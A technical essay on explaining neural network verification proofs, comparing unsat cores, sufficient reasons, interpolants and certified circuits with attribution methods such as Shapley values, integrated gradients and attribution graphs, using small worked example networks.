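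A handful of neurons is few enough to inspect, so Banerjee and colleagues computed how strongly the top-ranked neuron responds to each pixel, averaged over 100 random images from the region. In standard networks, it responded to parts of the object and to the background, which they regard as spurious. In networks with certified training, it did not respond to most of the background or to some meaningful parts of the object. With adversarial training, it responded to fewer spurious pixels, and with COLT, it came closest to responding to the object alone. Two networks can therefore have the same guarantee for the same image while their proofs depend on quite different features.

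The evidence for this comparison is fairly weak. The researchers judged the maps by eye on selected images, and an average over 100 samples does not guarantee anything about the rest of the region. In the conference version, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) say more cautiously that proofs of standard networks rely "more" on spurious features, and that proofs of certified networks only sometimes lose meaningful ones.

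A sufficient set of proof features also differs from an unsat core, because removing a constraint from a core leaves the variable free to take any value, while pruning a neuron fixes its contribution at zero. Suppose the margin is 3·n1 - 2·n2, where n1 lies between 1 and 2 and n2 between 0 and 1.4. The margin is at least 3 - 2.8 = 0.2, so the property holds. SuPFEx prunes n2, finds that 3·n1 is at least 3, and reports that n1 is sufficient. But the original proof also depends on n2 staying below 1.5, which an engineer who looked only at n1 would miss. The neurons that SuPFEx keeps are enough to prove the property for the pruned network, which is not the network in use.

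The 2024 version also notes that if the constants in the last layer already favor the correct class, the smallest sufficient set is empty and explains nothing. Banerjee and colleagues therefore now require the set to retain important features as well as being small and sufficient. They also point out that proof features depend on the verifier and on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can have different proof features. In practice, the verifier mattered little. On properties that both DeepZ and the less precise interval method could prove, the top neuron was the same in at least 97.9% of cases, and the whole set was identical in 82% to 97%.

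Later work has used neurons to define the region itself. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest set of neurons whose on-off states are enough to guarantee a predicted class. The claim covers every input that produces this pattern of states, instead of a small box around one image, and the paper reports that this extends the verifiable range by several orders of magnitude. For the large image classifier VGG-19, the paper could only estimate which neurons are essential.

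### Cores over input features

A core can also consist of facts about one input. A sufficient reason for a network's classification of an image is a minimal set of input features whose values alone rule out every other class. To test a set, the verifier fixes those features at their observed values, lets the others vary and searches for an input with a different class. If the result is UNSAT, the set is sufficient. A sufficient reason is therefore a minimal unsat core in which each constraint has the form "this feature has its observed value". It explains a decision the network did make by proving that no other decision is possible while those features are fixed.

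Its counterpart, a contrastive reason, is a minimal set of features that can change the answer if they vary while the rest stay fixed. To show that a set can change the answer, the verifier must return SAT.

Suppose a network has three input features, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes exactly when x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. One unit can do this, because ReLU(2·x1 + x2 + x3 - 2) is positive for exactly those inputs. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is yes.

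- **Sufficient reasons:** {1, 2} and {1, 3}. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, x3 makes no difference, and the same holds with x2 and x3 exchanged.
- **Contrastive reasons:** {1} and {2, 3}. Setting x1 to 0 changes the answer, and so does setting both x2 and x3 to 0.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, the contrastive reason could change the answer without touching the features that are supposed to guarantee it. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, state the full relationship, called hitting-set duality. A minimal set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive reason is a sufficient reason, and a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason is a contrastive reason. For example, a set that overlaps both of the contrastive reasons {1} and {2, 3} needs feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the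 sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A set that overlaps both of those needs either feature 1 alone or features 2 and 3 together, which are the original contrastive reasons.

This duality gives a lower limit on the size of any sufficient reason. A feature that can change the answer alone, such as feature 1, belongs to every sufficient reason. Such features are fairly easy to find, because the verifier holds all the others fixed. Bassan and Katz use them, together with contrastive pairs, to calculate the limit. If the method finds a reason with seven features and the limit is five, that reason is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest. In the three-feature example, every sufficient reason must include feature 1 and at least one of the contrastive pair {2, 3}, so both two-feature reasons are as small as possible.

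A tool also cannot free several features just because each is unnecessary when tested alone. At (1, 1, 1), either x2 or x3 can vary without changing the answer, but if both vary, the answer can become no. The usual method therefore tests features one after another in a fixed order, which takes hundreds of verifier calls for an image. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reduces the repeated work by reusing contradictions found in earlier calls. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first looks for reasons on a smaller, abstract version of the network and then refines them. A call can also be inconclusive, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) allows for in its definition of a verifier. The tool then has to keep the feature, so the set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

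*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features in a single step. For each rival class, CROWN gives a linear upper limit on the rival's lead over the correct class. This limit is the sum of a starting value and the most that each freed feature could add. Suppose the starting value is -1 and three pixels could add 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Freeing the first two raises the limit to -0.3, so the rival still cannot win. Freeing all three would raise it to 0.2, which no longer rules out a win. FAME greedily frees features while every rival's limit stays at or below zero, recomputes the limits for the remaining features, and repeats. It can then pass the result to VeriX+, the leading earlier tool, which uses Marabou to free any features that CROWN was too imprecise to free.

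The table compares the average number of pixels in the reason and the average time per image. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
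| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME by itself was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times as fast on the last one. Its reasons were smaller on three of them, but on the fully connected traffic sign network they were about 6% larger than those of VeriX+, even after the final step. This is possible because both tools end with minimal sets, from which no pixel can be removed, but the sets differ and need not be small.

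These reasons are also long. They list 114 or 224 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, which is too many to state in a sentence. Bassan and Katz suggest bundling related features, such as patches of neighboring pixels, and treating each bundle as a single feature. The guarantee also covers only small changes, since the free pixels could change by at most 0.05 in the MNIST tests and 0.01 in the traffic sign tests.

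Boumazouza and colleagues averaged only over images whose class can change somewhere within the region. For all other images, the sufficient reason is the empty set, because the class stays the same even if every pixel varies within the region. So once a verifier has proved a behavior impossible over the whole region, a sufficient reason within that region adds no information. An explanation of the impossibility has to come from the network's weights and units, as in the core of Query A, or from asking how far the region could grow.

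### Finding a larger region in the proof

A Craig interpolant can answer the question about the region. When two groups of constraints contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement that follows from the first group, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that occur in both. If the first group describes the input and the second describes the network and the unwanted behavior, the interpolant is a condition on the inputs that is enough to rule out the behavior.

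Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, extract interpolants from UNSAT proofs to explain classifications. A network from Kolárik and colleagues shows how this works. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1 - x3)

The network outputs class 1 if h1 is at least four times h2, and class 2 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so it outputs class 1. Any two of the three observed values form a sufficient reason, for example x1 = 1 and x3 = 3.

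The model can choose class 2 only if h2 is positive, which requires x1 + x3 < x2, and x2 is at most 4. The input gives x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3, so x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which contradicts this. The inequality x1 + x3 ≥ 4 is an interpolant. It guarantees class 1 for every input that satisfies it, including many with different values of x1 and x3, and it shows that the sum of the two features matters. It also explains why class 2 is impossible for those inputs, because it prevents h2, the only unit that favors class 2, from switching on.

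Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on a network that estimates heart attack risk from 13 features. Finding a sufficient reason took 13 solver calls and 0.08 seconds on average, and 38% of the features became free. Interpolation took one call and 0.04 seconds, and it loosened the limits on all 13 features. Some of the results related features to each other, such as age and cholesterol. But they were harder to read, with 51 inequalities on average, compared with about eight conditions in the sufficient reasons. With one variant of the method, reducing the 51 inequalities to an irreducible core left about four, but took almost 17 seconds. On larger networks for obesity levels and handwritten digits, this step did not finish within two hours. One type of interpolant for the digits had more than 67,000 inequalities.

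Covering more inputs isn't always an improvement either. For Query A, "x lies between -1 and 1" is an interpolant, and so is every wider range up to "x lies strictly between -1.5 and 1.5". The widest range is correct and covers the most inputs, but the network's output y is the distance of x from zero, so this range is just the set of inputs for which y is below 1.5. The most general explanation of any impossibility restates the claim in this way.

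### How engineers already use cores

Engineers who verify conventional control software met the same problem ten years ago. Their model checkers try to prove that a system can never reach a bad state. If the proof fails, the tool returns a counterexample, but if it succeeds, the user usually learns nothing more. In *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) proposed also returning the parts of the system model that the proof needs. They had considered asking for the most general system that satisfies the property, but found the answer "disappointing" because it is a system that may do anything as long as it satisfies the property. So they restricted the answer to parts of the original model.

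Their example is a small filter that combines its input with its previous output through some function f, takes the absolute value and adds the result to a running total. The total never becomes negative. The core leaves out f, because the absolute value can't be negative whatever f returns. A method that only traced which parts feed into the output would have kept f.

Ghassabani and colleagues list several uses for these cores:

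- **Finding weak properties.** If the proof needs only a small part of the model, the property may say less than its author intended, or the model may contain an error.
- **Finding missing requirements.** If a part of the model appears in none of the cores, perhaps nobody has written a requirement for it.
- **Traceability.** Certification standards for safety-critical systems usually require a table that links each requirement to the parts of the design that fulfill it, and cores can fill in that table automatically.
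- **Unreachable code.** When the tool proves that a piece of code can never run, the core gives the reason.

The first use would carry over directly to neural networks. The others are harder to transfer, because neurons usually lack the names and purposes that parts of a software model have. Ghassabani and colleagues also note that a property can have several minimal cores, which raises doubts about engineers' habit of speaking of "the" traceability table.

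### Whether people understand cores

The measurements reported for FAME and for space explanations are sizes, running times and the range of inputs covered, none of which shows whether a reader understands the result. *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems* (2019) looked at how people explain that something is impossible. It gave ten doctoral students in computer science at TU Wien grid puzzles with no solution, such as a grid in which obstacles cut off some of the cells. The students had to mark the area that explained why the puzzle had no solution.

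The researchers expected the students to mark the obstacles around the unreachable cells, since those make the puzzle unsolvable and are what a core would contain. But some students marked the unreachable cells instead. They understood that the puzzle had no solution, but they pointed to where it fails rather than what makes it fail. The researchers concluded that people differ in what they mean by an "explanation", and that anyone who wants the obstacles has to ask for them explicitly. Ten computer scientists and a few grids are weak evidence about how engineers read proofs about neural networks. Still, even on puzzles small enough to take in at a glance, a core would not have matched the reason some students gave.

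## Putting the same question to attribution and circuit methods

Unlike unsat cores and interpolants, which start from something a network cannot do, attribution and circuit methods start from an output the network gave and look for the inputs or components that produced it. Researchers use these methods much more widely than proofs, partly because they work on models far too large for any verifier. But it is unclear how much they reveal about a behavior that never occurs. Two networks from earlier sections are small enough for us to check this by hand.

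### Where the credit goes in the small network

The small network takes x between -1 and 1 and computes h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(-x) and y = h1 + h2. At x = 0.5, h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0 and y is 0.5.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Here it is 1, because y rises as fast as x. The whole gradient comes through h1, since h2 stays at zero on both sides of x = 0.5.

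Integrated gradients is a method that compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that often consists of zeros. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives the score of feature i as

(x_i - x'_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i on the straight line from x' to x)

where f is the network, x the input and x' the baseline. The scores divide the difference between the two outputs among the features. With a baseline of 0, x gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If we divide this between the hidden units, h1 gets 0.5 and h2 gets nothing.

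Activation patching is an experiment in which a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the value of one component from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes. Copying h1 from a run at x = 0 lowers y from 0.5 to 0, but copying h2 from that run does not change y.

An attribution graph traces how a language model arrived at its output on one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025. They first train a substitute for parts of the model, built from features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than neurons. They then draw a node for every active feature and an arrow for every direct effect. An arrow's strength is the activation of its source feature multiplied by the connection weight. For the small network, the graph would run from x to h1 to y, with both arrows at strength 0.5, and h2 would not appear.

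All four methods credit h1, which correctly describes this run. But Query A, whether y can reach 1.5, is UNSAT because of both units. If h2 could be 1 while h1 is 0.5, y would be 1.5. An engineer who concluded from these scores that h2 doesn't matter would miss half the reason y can't reach 1.5.

A different reference input can give h2 a nonzero score. With a baseline of -1, where y is 1, integrated gradients accounts for the fall in y from 1 to 0.5 by giving 0.5 to h1 and -1 to h2, so the inactive unit has the score with the larger magnitude. This answers the contrastive question of why y is 0.5 rather than 1. The same method cannot explain why y is never 1.5, because that would require a baseline at which y is 1.5, and no such input exists.

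Patching h2 = 1 from the run at x = -1 into the run at x = 0.5 changes y to 1.5, the output that Query A proves impossible. This happens because the patch combines values that no single input can produce together. Patching therefore shows what a component would do in a given setting, even if the network can never be in that setting.

### Scores for features, reasons in sets

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s as a way to divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a network, researchers treat each input feature as a player and choose a function v that assigns a value to every set S of features. The usual v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their observed values and the others vary at random. With n features, the score of feature i is the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of

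|S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! × (v(S with i added) - v(S))

where |S| is the number of features in S. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the average changes when feature i comes up, and averaging over all possible orders.

Take the network that outputs yes exactly when x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1, and count yes as 1 and no as 0. At (1, 1, 1), with every feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, the values are:

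| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| x1 | 3/4 |
| x2, or x3, or both | 1/2 |
| x1 and at least one other | 1 |

The Shapley values are 11/24 for x1 and 1/12 each for x2 and x3. They add up to 5/8, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 3/8. The ranking is sensible, but it does not identify the two sufficient reasons, x1 with x2 and x1 with x3.

A second model computes (11·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 - 3)/12 and answers yes if the result is above 1/2. At (1, 1, 1) the result is 1, and the Shapley values are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, the same as in the first model. But here x1 = 1 alone guarantees a yes, since the result is then at least 2/3, while in the first model x1 = 1 still allows a no. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores which features guarantee the answer.

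The scores also depend on choices that reports often leave out. If we represent a missing feature by 0 instead of a random value, the Shapley values for the first model become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The table shows each feature's share of the total under each method. For integrated gradients, f is the ReLU unit that computes the answer in the previous section, ReLU(2·x1 + x2 + x3 - 2).

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
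|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, missing features random | 73% | 13% | 13% |
| Shapley values, missing features set to 0 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 50% | 25% | 25% |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that such disagreements are not failures, because different baselines correspond to different questions. On this view, a researcher goes wrong by not stating the baseline or by presenting one set of scores as the only correct one. The paper adds that "the Shapley value" of a feature is underdetermined unless the researcher also specifies the function v. It also cites an earlier study by Sturmfels and colleagues in which integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and with an average baseline could disagree about the sign of most features' scores.

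### When the most important feature scores zero

In some cases the ranking itself is misleading. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a model with two features and these outputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x2. But the Shapley value of x1 is 0, while that of x2 is 0.25. Fixing x1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1. Fixing x2 first raises it from 0.75 to 1.25, and fixing x1 then lowers it to 1. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so x1's effects of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel.

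Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can have a Shapley score of zero and that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the feature with the largest score is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

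This also happens in models that weren't built to produce it. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) checked two published decision trees, a medical one and one that judges whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible inputs (19.7%) in the first tree and 82 of 486 (16.8%) in the second. For one patient, age and the absence of vomiting were enough to determine the tree's answer, and so were age and living in a rural area. Absence of vomiting and living in a rural area each scored 0.045. Petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, were irrelevant but scored -0.143, which is larger in absolute value. On five other models built from public datasets, the share of affected inputs ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

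Huang and Marques-Silva also answer several objections to this line of work. One is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them proves nothing. They reply that they cannot imagine a meaning of "importance" under which such scores would not mislead a decision-maker, and that irrelevant features also never appear in a minimal adversarial example, which is a smallest set of changes that alters the answer. Another objection is that other versions of Shapley values exist. They reply that their first experiments with baselines found even more problems.

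The objection has some merit, though. In the two-feature model, x2 does affect the output when x1 is 0, so it is reasonable for a method that averages over all inputs to give x2 a nonzero score. Relevance, by contrast, concerns only what can guarantee or change the answer for the particular input. The scores mislead people who read an average as a guarantee, for example by taking a score of zero to mean that changing the feature cannot matter. Huang and Marques-Silva quote early advocates of the method who encouraged roughly this reading by promising that the scores would reflect any effect a feature might have.

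By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues had shifted the blame from Shapley values themselves to the usual v. They propose to replace it with a function that is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the answer and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score zero. The new scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the first three-feature model and 1, 0 and 0 for the second, so they do distinguish the two models. But computing v now takes a verifier call for every set S, which would take too long for large models, so Marques-Silva and colleagues check sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. Their tool's rankings are therefore correct only for that sample. These rankings had almost nothing in common with those of SHAP, the most popular program for estimating Shapley values.

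### Scores that cannot beat guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* a more general limit for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

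Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of approval. A test based on the attribution can make two kinds of error, so Bilodeau and colleagues measure its sensitivity and its specificity, the rates at which it correctly answers yes and correctly answers no. They take the worst case over all models that fit each answer. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

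No test that uses only the attribution can guarantee better performance than a coin flip, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%.

The small network shows why. With x = 0.5 and a baseline of -0.5, the output is 0.5 at both points, so completeness forces the score to be zero, even though y rises as fast as x near x = 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 for every input also gets a score of zero. With a baseline of -1, the score is -0.5, which seems to suggest that raising x lowers y, although near x = 0.5 it raises y. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behavior near the input fixed and changes it farther away to give the score any desired value.

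The theorem assumes that the model could be any function in a large class, and ReLU networks are flexible enough to meet this assumption. It also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighborhood in question. Someone who knows more about the model may do better, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients still did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

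Gradients are guaranteed to identify correctly whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times on changed inputs. A verifier does something similar, but it covers every value in the interval instead of a sample.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. Its groups and the sufficient reasons in the previous section come from different methods, but neither requires dividing a joint effect among individual features.

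### Features that stay inactive

Attribution graphs have a related problem, which the Anthropic researchers who introduced them list among the method's limitations. Their substitute models have up to tens of millions of features, so to keep a graph readable they leave out every feature that is inactive on the prompt. But an inactive feature can matter because other features have suppressed it.

In their example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, has features that lead it to decline a question, and features associated with familiar people suppress them. When the model invents a fact about someone whose name it recognizes, part of the explanation is that the declining features were off. A standard graph does not show these inactive features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about a famous athlete with prompts about an invented name. A user who already suspects that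 a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but the method's main attraction is that users don't need such suspicions in advance.

In the small network, the missing piece would be an arrow from x to h2 with a strength of -0.5. It would show that the input that activates h1 also holds h2 at zero. This comes much closer to the reason for Query A, but it only describes x = 0.5, and the certificate extends it to every x in the region.

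Work from 2026 addresses part of this problem in smaller networks by proving that a circuit still accounts for the output when the components outside it vary. No comparable guarantee exists for the graphs of large language models.

### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to prove that a circuit matches its network on every input in a region. Researchers usually test a circuit only on a set of example inputs, by setting everything outside the circuit to fixed values, such as zeros or averages, and checking that the network's output barely changes.

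To check this, they build a larger network that contains the original and a copy reduced to the circuit, and give both the same input. They then use the verifier to determine whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ. This is an ordinary behavior query about the combined network. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the circuit is input-robust.

In the small network, suppose the circuit is h1 alone, with h2 set to zero. The circuit and the network agree exactly for every x between 0.4 and 0.6, but not for every x between -1 and 1. At x = -1, the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0. With any tolerance below 1, a circuit for the full region must therefore contain both units, even though h2 got no credit at x = 0.5.

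An impossibility proof about a certified circuit can also apply to the network. If the circuit's output never exceeds 1 and the network's output always stays within 0.2 of the circuit's, the network's output never exceeds 1.2, so it can't reach 1.5. This works only if the circuit's certificate and the impossibility claim cover the same region. The argument is similar to the proofs about simplified networks described earlier.

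Setting the outside components to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in the real network. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit runs on one input while the outside components take the values they would have on any other input in the region. The encoding again combines two copies, but now gives them separate inputs and passes the outside components' values from the full network to the circuit. If h1 is the circuit, x = 0.5 and h2 can take any value from 0 to 1, the output ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The test fails for any tolerance below 1, which correctly shows that h2 can't be ignored.

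### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six components. It combines them with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components are:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = x1 and v3 = x1
- v4 = x1 XOR x2 and v5 = x1 XOR x2
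- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs x2. Several circuits compute the same function, and they satisfy increasingly strict definitions:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks the circuit | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
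| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit exists | v1 |

Removing any one component from the circuit {v1, v2, v3} breaks it, so it looks minimal, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves {v1}, which still works. The circuits {v2, v4} and {v1} have no component in common, so a researcher who found either one could explain the output completely and correctly without mentioning any part of the other.

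One pass of deletion yields a subset-minimal unsat core, but it may not yield a subset-minimal circuit, because removing components can break a circuit and removing more can repair it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must meet both guarantees, the patching region includes the input region, and the network can produce any mixture of component values from different inputs. One pass is then enough. The last assumption is demanding, and the small network violates it because h1 and h2 can each be 1, but never together. The same limit on h1 and h2 makes Query A and Query B UNSAT.

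The search for the smallest circuit uses a duality like the one between sufficient and contrastive reasons. A blocking set is a group of components such that any circuit that leaves out the whole group fails. Every working circuit therefore contains at least one member of each blocking set, and under the same assumptions, a smallest collection of components that does so is a smallest circuit. In the small network over its full region, {h1} and {h2} are both blocking sets, so the circuit needs both units. For larger networks, the method searches only for small blocking sets, which gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs, the circuit from the simple one-pass method was as small as this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit works.

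The experiments compared certified circuits with circuits tested only on sampled inputs. The networks classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or process runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The circuit components are neurons for MNIST and, for the other datasets, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image. The table gives averages over about 100 circuits per dataset.

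| Dataset | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All the certified circuits held by construction, because the method removes a component only when the verifier confirms that the circuit holds without it. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in a small region around the inputs used to find them, and adding an average of one to three components fixed this. Circuits found by setting outside components to zeros or averages did little better on patching robustness, with 33% to 63% passing.

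These are small vision networks, and a single certified circuit for CIFAR-10 took most of an hour. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to networks that verifiers can handle.

### One label, two attention heads

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a similar idea to attention in GPT-2. An attention head gives each token in a text a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it, and the weights add up to 1. The paper examines whether three properties of these weights survive every small change to the embeddings: which token gets the most weight, how much total weight a chosen set of tokens gets, and how concentrated the weights are.

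Wang and colleagues had earlier labeled two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate-token heads, which respond when a name occurs a second time. The paper tested them on 60 sentences with a repeated name. When every number in the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified that head 0.10 kept the same top token in all 60 sentences, but certified this for head 0.1 in only one (1.7%). At 0.001, it certified 95% of the sentences for head 0.10 and none for head 0.1. At 0.002, certification failed for both heads.

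The paper slightly overstates its case when it describes this difference as invisible to researchers inspecting single inputs. With unmodified embeddings, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern in all 60 sentences and head 0.1 in only 36, so ordinary inspection would have revealed a difference, though a much smaller one. A missing certificate also doesn't prove that the top token can change. Still, the shared label suggested that the two heads could be treated alike, and the bounds give good reason to doubt that.

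The changes are also tiny. In BERT-tiny, another model in the paper, the two closest tokens in the vocabulary are 0.030 apart, 60 times the change used to separate the heads. No change of wording would fit inside a region that small. A further test on BERT-tiny used a region containing five paraphrases of a sentence and everything between them. Two heads that looked identical under small changes showed differences in that region.

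The researchers also compared their bounds with gradients in an artificial model with 1,218 parameters and two heads. Either head could be removed without losing accuracy on normal inputs. One head scored about 50,000 times as high as the other on a gradient measure of sensitivity, which suggested removing the lower-scoring head. The bounds showed that the lower-scoring head was the one whose attention followed the input, so the researchers kept it. Over 20 training runs, models pruned using the bounds averaged 84.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5% for those pruned by gradient. The two methods chose different heads in only eight of the runs, and the researchers describe the test as a minimal proof of concept.

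### Whether these bounds are certificates

For the first layer, the method bounds the attention scores with algebra that is meant to cover every point in the region. For deeper layers, it replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds an error term for the difference. A proof would need an upper limit on this error. The researchers instead measure the error at 30 sampled points and multiply the largest value by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.

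The factor of 1.5 was too small for GPT-2's next-token predictions, and an attack changed two predictions that had been certified. Raising the factor to 2 removed both errors but reduced the share of certified predictions at the largest perturbation from 54% to 40%. The researchers report that attacks found no further errors in 450 combinations of input and perturbation size. These tests are useful evidence, but they don't prove that there are no other errors.

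The method could instead use a strict limit on the error. In a small test model, that limit was at least 75 times the sampled error with its safety factor. The paper treats this gap as reassuring, but it shows only how much larger the strict limit is. With error terms that large, few of the results for deeper layers would probably hold.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile with its claim that no certified result was contradicted. In one test on GPT-2's first layer, the method certified the total weight on the chosen token for 95.4% of queries, but attacks left it intact for only 89.0%. If both figures cover the same queries, some certifications must be wrong, and the paper explains the gap by saying attacks succeeded on certified queries. The comparison of heads 0.1 and 0.10 uses a different calculation. In the same test, that calculation certified 70.2% of queries and attacks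 left 72.7% intact, which is consistent with a sound method.

A checking program could repeat the arithmetic for the deeper layers, but it could not confirm that twice the largest error in 30 samples is an upper limit. These results are better described as estimates that have survived attacks than as certificates.

### What attribution can find that a verifier cannot

Attribution does a different job from proof, so it should not be judged as a substitute for it. Gradients take a single backward pass, so researchers can compute them for networks with billions of parameters. Attribution graphs take more work, but Anthropic has produced them for a commercial language model.

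Someone also has to specify what a verifier should check. Researchers could test heads 0.1 and 0.10 for stability only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads seemed to do. But attribution graphs can reveal a mechanism that nobody specified in advance. Anthropic researchers used them to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming poem, represents possible rhyme words before it starts the line that will end with one of them.

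Attribution can therefore supply the behavior queries that a verifier needs. In the small network, attribution assigns all the credit to h1 at x = 0.5 and to h2 at x = -0.5. An engineer who notices this might guess that the two units are never active together, and can then test that guess by running Query B on a verifier.

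## Judging whether a proof explains or only verifies

Suppose the input of the small network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), can take only the 201 values from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Two easy proofs show that y never reaches 1.5. The first runs the network on all 201 values and finds that the highest output is 1. The second is the earlier argument, which adds the upper lines for the two units, (x + 1)/2 and (1 - x)/2, so that x cancels. A checker would accept either proof, but most people would say that only the second gives a reason, which is that changing x raises the limit on one unit by as much as it lowers the limit on the other.

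Philosophers have argued about this difference since antiquity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both are logically sound, but only the second kind explains its conclusion. Proclus, an ancient commentator on Euclid, held that proofs by contradiction never explain their conclusions. A Farkas vector is a proof by contradiction, so on this view no such certificate could explain anything. That seems too strict, because leaving out the unwanted condition usually turns the same multipliers into a direct proof, such as the proof that y is at most 1.

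### What philosophers require of an explanation

Marc Lange's account of *explanation by constraint* comes closest to impossibility proofs. We can't divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three friends because 23 is not divisible by 3, which rules out every method of dividing them. Similarly, no one could walk a circuit through old Königsberg that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Passing through a part of the city uses two bridges, one to enter and one to leave, so every part would need an even number of bridges, but all four had an odd number. Lange argues that such facts explain because they hold with a stronger necessity than ordinary laws of nature.

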